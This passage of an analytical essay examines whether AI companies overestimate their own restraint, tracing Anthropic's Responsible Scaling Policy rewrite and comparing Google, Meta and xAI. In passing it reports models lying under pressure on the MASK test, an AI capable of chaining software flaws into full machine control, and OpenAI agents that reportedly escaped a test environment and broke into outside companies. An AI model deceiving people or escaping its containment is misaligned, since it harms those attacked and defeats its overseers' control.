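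He expected the early policies to be rough drafts. Some of their requirements looked unachievable to him even then, but he assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do, that progress might make hard things possible, and that otherwise people would eventually "figure something out". He did not foresee that Anthropic's policy would come to look like a promise that was very hard to revise. If he had, he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version.

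Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for a rewrite of the policy the next month. When he published his account in February 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. People generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do this in time except to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

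He thought a pause by one company would be a mistake, because rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity and officials would probably see it as a false alarm. A company loses the ability to show that its models are safe well before it can convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic entered this grey zone in May 2025. Nine months later, after paying for a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

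A goal that seemed out of reach also stopped motivating people. Teams worked with urgency when preparing for ASL-3. Faced with ASL-4, they could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will probably finish faster if she tries to beat her own record than if she tries to beat the world record.

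His most important observation is that everyone assessing the models knew that declaring a higher threshold crossed would be extremely damaging to the company. He thought it would also do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished that the pressure did not exist.

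### How a costly pledge affects the judgement of danger

In the restraint-bias hypothesis, outside pressure gradually weakens a limit. Karnofsky describes a second mechanism, in which the limit itself creates pressure on whoever decides whether it applies. The company can avoid pausing without breaking its promise by concluding that the condition for a pause has not been met.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at p. If she declares it crossed, the company loses C. If she stays silent and the model has crossed, it runs without the right safeguards, which does harm H. If she weighs the two, she will declare the threshold crossed when p × H is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H.

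Suppose H is 100. If the safeguards cost 10, she declares at any probability above 10%. If a declaration means a long pause that costs 70, she declares only above 70%. If ambiguous tests leave her at 40%, she takes precautions in the first case and does nothing in the second. A harsher pledge can therefore lead to less caution on the same evidence.

Higher thresholds are supposed to mark greater dangers, so H should rise with C. But the company bears nearly all of C, while most of H falls on other people, so an assessor who thinks mainly of the company will feel the increase in H less strongly than the increase in C. Besides, under the policy the assessor was supposed to determine whether the model had the capability, not to weigh H against C. That is a factual question, and the cost of the answer is irrelevant to it.

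The assessor may never notice that she is weighing anything. Doctors who accepted lunches, and the mock litigants who read the same lawsuit papers from opposite sides, sincerely believed conclusions that suited them. Someone who dreads a pause may find the weaknesses in an alarming test more quickly than those in a reassuring one. Her estimate might then fall from 75% to 65%, and the pause would no longer seem necessary. Karnofsky's statement that the company made no unreasonable calls deserves to be taken seriously, but it cannot settle the matter, because when the evidence supports either answer, each judgement can be reasonable and all of them can still lean the same way.

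The record up to February 2026 fits the calculation. In May 2025, when ASL-3 safeguards were affordable, Anthropic adopted them without proof of danger. In February 2026 it declined to declare the AI R&D-4 threshold crossed, although it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and the company voluntarily published a document similar to a safety case. The pressure would have been strongest at higher levels, which Anthropic had not reached when it removed the pledge.

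Anthropic's behaviour after version 3.0 offers a rough test of whether the consequences of declaring a threshold met had been distorting its judgement. If they had, the company should have become readier to make such a declaration. The relevant threshold is for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier pace, with automation of research as a plausible major cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if capabilities normally grew ninefold a year, they would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

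In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

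Nine months after removing the pledge, Anthropic declared that a threshold had been crossed, based on a forecast. Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required security that the company thought it could not achieve without something like a pause. The new policy instead requires it to pursue a list of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of sabotage. This is what Karnofsky's explanation predicts, but it isn't strong confirmation, because the models had also improved a great deal since February and a company that sells shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose risks it might otherwise keep to itself.

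Some pressure probably remains. METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. The baseline has also changed. Version 3.0 measured the doubling against progress between 2018 and 2024, but version 3.4 also measures it against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic believes its progress sped up in 2025 mainly for reasons other than AI's help. If that faster period counts towards the baseline, the threshold becomes harder to reach.

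An outside assessor with no stake in the company could reduce the pressure if it can publish what it finds. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out for METR, but it redacted nothing. The company gave METR far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, on the question where the company's own judgement was under the most pressure.

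### Giving in to the market, or correcting a mistake

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied to Time that the company had given in to the market. He argued that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. His argument may be right, but it doesn't support the denial very well, because competitors are part of the market. Kaplan seems to have meant that Anthropic was not simply after the money. A company can change course because of commercial pressure and still have good reasons.

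Karnofsky put less weight on competition and saw the rewrite mainly as learning from design flaws. He argued that rigid promises are useful only if the people making them can predict what will be worth doing years later, which he now thought was harder than he had once believed. Such a promise may oblige a sincere company to do the wrong thing, and an insincere one will drop it as soon as keeping it harms the company's interests. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits instead of treating any loosening as dishonourable.

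Karnofsky's explanation for the change differs slightly from the policy's. In the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", meaning that each developer would take more care if the others did too. Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause. If he is right, rivals are unlikely to take up Anthropic's new offer to adopt stricter safeguards when others do, at least without regulation.

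The critics who commented on his account mostly accepted that a policy could change, but they objected to the scale of this change. One wrote that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the link between danger and pausing, which many supporters had seen as the point of the policy. This critic said that people had chosen careers because they relied on the promise. Another argued that someone who can change a commitment whenever they like hasn't committed to anything, and that Anthropic should have told people in 2023 to treat the policy as a statement of current intentions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise concluded that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions.

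Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. An employee who had defended the policy in public explained that he had only claimed that its text stated clear conditions for a pause, not that the text would never change. The distinction is fair, but listeners were unlikely to draw it, because people who hear that a company has bound itself do not usually ask who can undo the commitment.

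Some commenters also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter remarked that he and Dario Amodei both stood to become extremely rich when the company's shares were listed. This doesn't show that his reasons were wrong, and he could have avoided a lot of criticism by saying less about the pressure he had felt. But he has a large stake in the company's success, and research on self-serving bias suggests that he would find the case against a costly limit persuasive whether or not it was correct.

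Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the overall danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that a company will not follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

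Their first reservation was that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, since reporting high risk will attract less attention than breaking a pledge. They also worried that other companies may loosen their own policies without adopting the new reports. If Anthropic believes that only regulation can solve the problem, they thought, it should campaign harder for it. They also thought Anthropic could have made less burdensome commitments, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval for releases above a certain level of capability.

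### What Anthropic overestimated

Parts of this history look like restraint bias. Anthropic made its most demanding promises about distant models and left the safeguards for them undefined, so it could not have known what keeping those promises would require. This resembles making a promise in a cold state, and Karnofsky's expectation that people would figure something out reflects the same state of mind. Employees who compared the policy to a mast evidently believed it would bind the company, but Anthropic removed the promise to pause before it had forced a long delay.

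The escape clause is evidence against this reading. The drafters considered competition from the start and allowed for it, which people confident in their own restraint have less reason to do. Anthropic widened the clause in 2024, a year and a half before it removed the pledge. Karnofsky, at least, never expected a long pause. Looking back, he said that he and others had overestimated how much the tests would reveal and how willing governments would be to act, neither of which is an overestimate of self-control. Confidence in the promise was probably strongest among ordinary staff and outside supporters, and weaker among those who had drafted it.

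The ambiguity of the tests fits well with the explanation that Anthropic changed its policy because of what it had learned, and the rewrite meets some of the conditions for honest learning. Anthropic gave its reasons, published a log of its changes and made some rules stricter, including by giving the trust new power over external reviews. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year, so its timing had little to do with the Pentagon dispute that was under way when version 3.0 appeared. But ambiguous tests do not by themselves favour a looser policy. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could equally decide to treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion for the higher levels, where such caution would have been far more expensive.

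Competition explains that difference better. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the policy itself that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". The escape clause already covered that situation. By removing the pledge early, Anthropic avoided having to invoke the clause, which would have involved a public explanation and an appeal to the government. Karnofsky defends the timing. He feared that if Anthropic waited until the last minute, other companies would conclude that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and he thought that moment might come soon. He also wanted to stop the damage the pledge was doing to the company's planning and risk assessments.

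The hypothesis also requires that confidence led Anthropic to accept more pressure, and there is little evidence that it did. Six days after publishing the RSP in 2023, the company announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion in it. On 12 February 2026, twelve days before it dropped the pledge, it announced that it had raised another $30 billion. Nothing public suggests that its leaders would have turned down either investment if they had trusted themselves less. They believed that they had to be at or near the frontier to influence the industry, and that required money on this scale.

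The pledge may also have increased the commercial pressure through other people's confidence in Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another, and the critics' complaint about careers suggests that the promise to pause was one of these practices. Talented staff helped Anthropic build better models, win customers and attract investors. If the promise did draw recruits, some of the people who overestimated Anthropic's restraint went to work there, and their trust helped create the commercial success that made the promise so hard to keep.

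Anthropic's leaders still express confidence in their restraint, but in more general terms. In November 2026 Amodei said that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that if the company ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He did not name a test for deciding this. Karnofsky has written a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and may adapt it for publication. Conditions written in advance would be better evidence of what he expects than another general assurance, even if they did not bind the company.

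## Google, Meta and xAI: do companies that promise less take on less pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic promised a good deal of restraint and then accepted heavy commercial pressure. Restraint bias would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if every frontier developer accepted such pressure, whatever its leaders believed about themselves. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have promised less. If they took on as much pressure, we don't need confidence to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did.

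The comparison cannot settle whether confidence leads companies to take on more commercial pressure, partly because a modest promise does not prove modest confidence. A company with few limits also has little to protect and so has little reason to avoid pressure. Its exposure is not evidence about whether companies with more limits were overconfident. Google, Meta and xAI can show that companies take on heavy pressure without professing much restraint, but they cannot show that confidence made no difference at Anthropic or OpenAI.

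At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five companies joined other developers in promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, but eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### DeepMind's conditions and Google's money

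Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. As conditions, its founders asked that Google not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board oversee it. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. The founders had suggested a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models that run in Google's products.

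The founders do not look overconfident. They expected a corporate owner to put pressure on their work, asked for protection before they sold, and kept asking afterwards. But they sold without a safeguard that could still bind Google if it changed its mind.

DeepMind has not had to find outside investors since Google bought it. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debts. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and its two founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot easily overrule them. Commercial pressure reaches DeepMind through Google's executives, who want models for their products and worry that chatbots will draw people away from the search engine, which earns most of the company's money. Google could afford to hold back a model for months. If it loosens its limits anyway, the need for outside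 capital cannot fully explain such lapses.

### The weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and in June published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind dates version 2.0 of its safety framework to the same day. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was one of the founders who had asked for the military ban in 2014. He and a colleague defended removing the list, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

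In 2018 the pledge calmed Google's staff and lost the company only one contract. By 2025 military demand for AI had grown and competitors had begun to meet it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Competition explains Google's reversal better than a need for money does, although Hassabis may simply have changed his mind about what democracies need. No public evidence suggests that Google sought military customers because it trusted itself to refuse weapons work.

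Hassabis has also warned that competitive "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This suggests he probably does not think his own company is immune. But since 2014 he has not had the final say over how much commercial pressure DeepMind accepts.

### Did Deep Think need new tests?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about hard problems. 9to5Google (2026) reported that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model users assumed it ran on, had scored 31.1%.

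According to Gallagher, Google had committed to new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". His watchdog group asked the company whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

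Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement and then said the gain in capability did not trigger the framework's requirements. This is not absurd, because ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and a model can get much better at them without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. But the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, covered any material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call anything else. Google had also treated the previous version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, differently. It released that model in August 2025 with a model card that included a full review under the framework, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

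If Google did run the extra tests, its lapse was mainly in disclosure. Even so, it interpreted its own rule in the way that let it release a finished product, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex the same month. Google did this even though it didn't depend on investors for its next round of funding. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who pointed out that companies attract criticism when they publish their risks, while those that publish nothing avoid it. This gives even a careful company a reason to disclose less.

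Google revised its framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version better overall, partly because of a higher security standard, but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

### xAI's rule about lying

Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation (Fortune, 2025). He founded xAI in 2023. The company announced a $6 billion funding round within a week of the Seoul summit, borrowed $5 billion in 2025 and raised another $20 billion in January 2026.

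xAI was slow to write down any limits. In February 2025 it published a draft framework (xAI, 2025) that applied only to "future models not currently in development". It promised an updated version within three months but took more than six. In July, before the update appeared, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without publishing any safety tests.

The finished version, dated 20 August, set a numerical limit, which is rare in these documents (xAI, 2025). The company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it, so a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass.

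Six days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was intended for coding and xAI did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. The rule had no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the test. Gallagher adds that a model that writes and runs code by itself is arguably a greater loss-of-control risk than one that only talks.

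A better defence would have been that MASK is the wrong test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. If so, breaking the limit did little direct harm, and xAI had a good reason to replace it. But the framework that xAI (2025) issued at the end of December, to comply with California's new law, repeated the limit word for word.

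Later models scored close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and xAI sold access to both modes. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. The rule may have led xAI to train its models to be slightly more honest, or to work on the test score, but two results just under the limit are too few to tell. By April 2026, xAI was using a modified version of the test, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

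xAI dropped the limit in June. Its new framework, which took effect on the 30th, commits the company to releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", but gives no figure for that (xAI, 2026). The company also dropped its other numerical limit, under which a model could answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The new framework is broader in some ways, adding harmful manipulation as a category of risk and requiring a full assessment at least once a year. Much of its vocabulary comes from a European Union code of practice, so the rewrite may have had more to do with regulators than with Grok's test results. But outsiders will find it much harder to tell if xAI breaks the new rule than they did when it broke the old one.

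This does not look like restraint bias, because the temptation was already near. xAI must have had Grok Code Fast 1 nearly finished when it published the rule. Either nobody compared the limit with the model's results, or somebody did and the company released the model anyway. In both cases, the limit seems to have mattered little to the people deciding on the release. xAI most resembles the decision-maker in the earlier illustration who minds a lapse less, and it took billions from investors without having claimed much restraint.

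### Meta closes its models and starts selling them

Meta built its reputation in AI on its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, so it lost little by giving them away. In February 2025 Meta published its first safety framework, in which it committed to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce.

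Both positions changed in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and announces private API access for selected partners. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, interprets this as preparation for competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

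Openness was never a safety limit, and Meta has arguably made its models safer by closing them. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, which can make its limits easier to enforce, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Closing the models also exposes Meta to new commercial pressure, because paying customers expect new models on time, and that pressure can make its limits harder to keep.

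On the day of the release, Meta also replaced its framework. The new one covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks, and applies to both open and closed models. Meta promises in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to deploy only models that meet the framework's standards and to publish a report on its tests and the reasons for its decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Meta's analysis of threats, but found that the company had weakened its commitment to pause, had not disclosed its thresholds, and had given its board no power over releases. Meta now tests for more dangers and tells outsiders more about the results, but is less committed to stopping.

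Like Google, Meta pays for its AI mainly out of advertising profits, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes, so he can ignore shareholders who want faster releases. But Meta spent about $72 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, so it would have to explain a long pause to investors.

### What the Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times since November 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. The evidence came mostly from what companies publish, along with a survey that five of the nine answered. Of the five companies compared here, only xAI did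 not answer the survey.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. On a scale where a D is worth 1 and a C is worth 2, Meta's score rose from 1.06 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 1.32 a year later, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65.

The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what rivals do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI is not among the four, but it had promised little and so had less to withdraw.

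The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey, and one indicator is whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The grades therefore partly measure agreement with the institute's outlook. The finding about pause commitments depends less on that outlook, because anyone can compare the old and new policies, although calling a change a retreat still involves judgement.

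### Keeping the cheap promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments of 2023. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether 16 companies had published evidence of meeting them by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. The average across the 16 companies was 53%. xAI had not signed the commitments.

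The two companies that claimed the most restraint also kept the largest share of their promises to the White House, much as smokers who are confident they can quit are more likely to do so than those who doubt it.

But most of these commitments cost little. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights, which is expensive. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so some of the eleven may have had good security that they didn't report. The wording was also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. The study didn't test whether a company would delay a valuable model. The institute's finding about pause pledges is more informative on that question.

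### Five companies side by side

| Company | A costly promise | Main sources of pressure | A clear lapse or retreat | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Outside investors, customers, rivals | Removed the promise | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Cap investors' profits | Outside investors, advertisers, rivals | Removed the cap | C (2.28) |
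| Google | Build no weapons | Its own products, rivals | Deleted the pledge | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Stop if a critical risk remains | Shareholders, its own products, rivals | Weakened its commitment to pause | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Release no model that lies half the time | Outside investors, lenders, rivals | Broke the rule in six days, later removed it | F (0.65) |

Companies that promised less did not avoid pressure. The most useful comparison is between Anthropic and xAI, two young companies that needed enormous amounts of outside money and took it. Anthropic had the most demanding safety policy in the industry, while xAI had barely a draft. Evidently, a company can take on that much commercial pressure without first professing great restraint.

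Google and Meta also retreated from their limits, even though they had profits to draw on and founders whom shareholders could not outvote. Rivalry is the only source of pressure all five companies share. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic stands out only because it talked so much about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, because they resisted laws that would have bound their rivals as well.

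Five companies are too few to establish much more than this. If they were ranked by the strength of their promises and again by their exposure to commercial pressure, two unrelated rankings would still match exactly once in 120 times. They would be within one swap of neighbouring companies about 4% of the time and within two swaps about 12% of the time, so only a nearly perfect match would be worth noticing. Nobody could rank exposure that precisely, because there is no obvious way to compare Google's fear of losing search users with the terms OpenAI accepted from SoftBank.

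The five companies are not independent cases either, because people from OpenAI started two of the others and each company watches what its rivals give up.

The hardest problem to overcome in comparing these five companies is that all of them are frontier developers. Training frontier models takes billions of dollars, so any leader who doubted their own restraint and turned the money down would not be on the list. The decisions of such leaders, if there were any, would show whether confidence matters, but this comparison leaves them out.

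## Three times Anthropic held back: Claude in 2022, Mythos and the Pentagon in 2026

If the people who run AI companies overestimate their restraint, they should tend to abandon their limits when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic has made at least three decisions that count against this prediction. It held back a chatbot that was ready before ChatGPT came out, withheld a model unusually good at breaking into software, and refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes. Such decisions are good evidence of restraint only if the company expected them to be costly, and better evidence still if it had set the limit before the pressure came.

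### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune, but decided to keep testing the chatbot internally because he didn't want to set off a race to build more powerful systems. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic held Claude back for a little over half a year, releasing it on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023, *Introducing Claude*).

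Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei has called it "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). But the size of the loss became clear only after ChatGPT succeeded, so it does not show how much Amodei was knowingly willing to give up. The account also comes from Anthropic's own leaders, well after the event, and such a small company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

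Anthropic had delayed Claude to avoid starting a race, so releasing it in 2023, when the race was already under way, was consistent with that reason. But it also meant that a rival could end Anthropic's restraint just by launching first.

The decision was more an example of avoiding temptation than of resisting it. Amodei stayed out of a market that he expected to push every company to rush, much as people with good self-control keep away from distractions. Someone with restraint bias would have entered the market and trusted himself to go slowly.

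By the middle of 2024 Anthropic sounded more confident. It had raised more than $7 billion, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company was betting safer technology would make more money. "So whenever I see competition," he said, "I'm like: Cool. Bring it on." That is close to the attitude the hypothesis describes, in which confidence makes further exposure to commercial pressure look harmless. But Clark may have meant only that safer products sell better, and no public evidence connects his confidence to a particular deal.

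Remembering the sacrifice could also make later concessions easier. Sah and Loewenstein found that residents became more willing to accept gifts after being reminded of their past sacrifices. Tech Newsday reported Amodei's remarks about 2022 on 25 February 2026, the day after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. There is no evidence that one affected the other, but a company that often recalls what it once gave up should be wary of this effect.

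### Nine weeks with Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. This ability could help software companies repair their products or help criminals attack them.

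Anthropic made Mythos available to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, and they would pay for any use beyond that. It hoped to sell models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

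Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but it passes high-risk requests, such as those about cybersecurity and biology, to Claude Opus 4.8. Updated versions of both models followed in September. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* gives the public version's price as $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

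Anthropic sold such models only after adding safeguards of the kind it had described, as it had said it would. But it alone judged whether those safeguards were good enough, and it was losing sales while it waited.

The other costs were modest. At Anthropic's own prices, the credits came to about a third of one percent of the $30 billion it had raised in February. The decision brought publicity and access to large customers, and made the company more useful to a government that had just blacklisted it. By May the administration was defending the blacklisting in court while working out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

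But it would be wrong to dismiss the restriction as marketing. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had also patched the flaws that Anthropic described, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's word about the danger.

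This clear evidence probably made the decision easier. In February 2025 Anthropic had faced a case closer to the grey zone that Holden Karnofsky described, when a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help terrorists make biological weapons. Its testers studied the results for hours but remained unsure, and Anthropic delayed the model for ten days, according to Hvylya, which retells an investigation by Time. The evidence about Mythos was much less ambiguous, and nine weeks of lost sales cost far less than a pause of several years.

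Anthropic also expected other developers to catch up soon. Axios reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A much longer delay would have cost Anthropic more while protecting the public less.

### The Pentagon's deadline

The dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is a harder test because Anthropic had set its limits in advance and knew what the department was threatening to do.

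Anthropic had sought military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

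The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

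On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He would also cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

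Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

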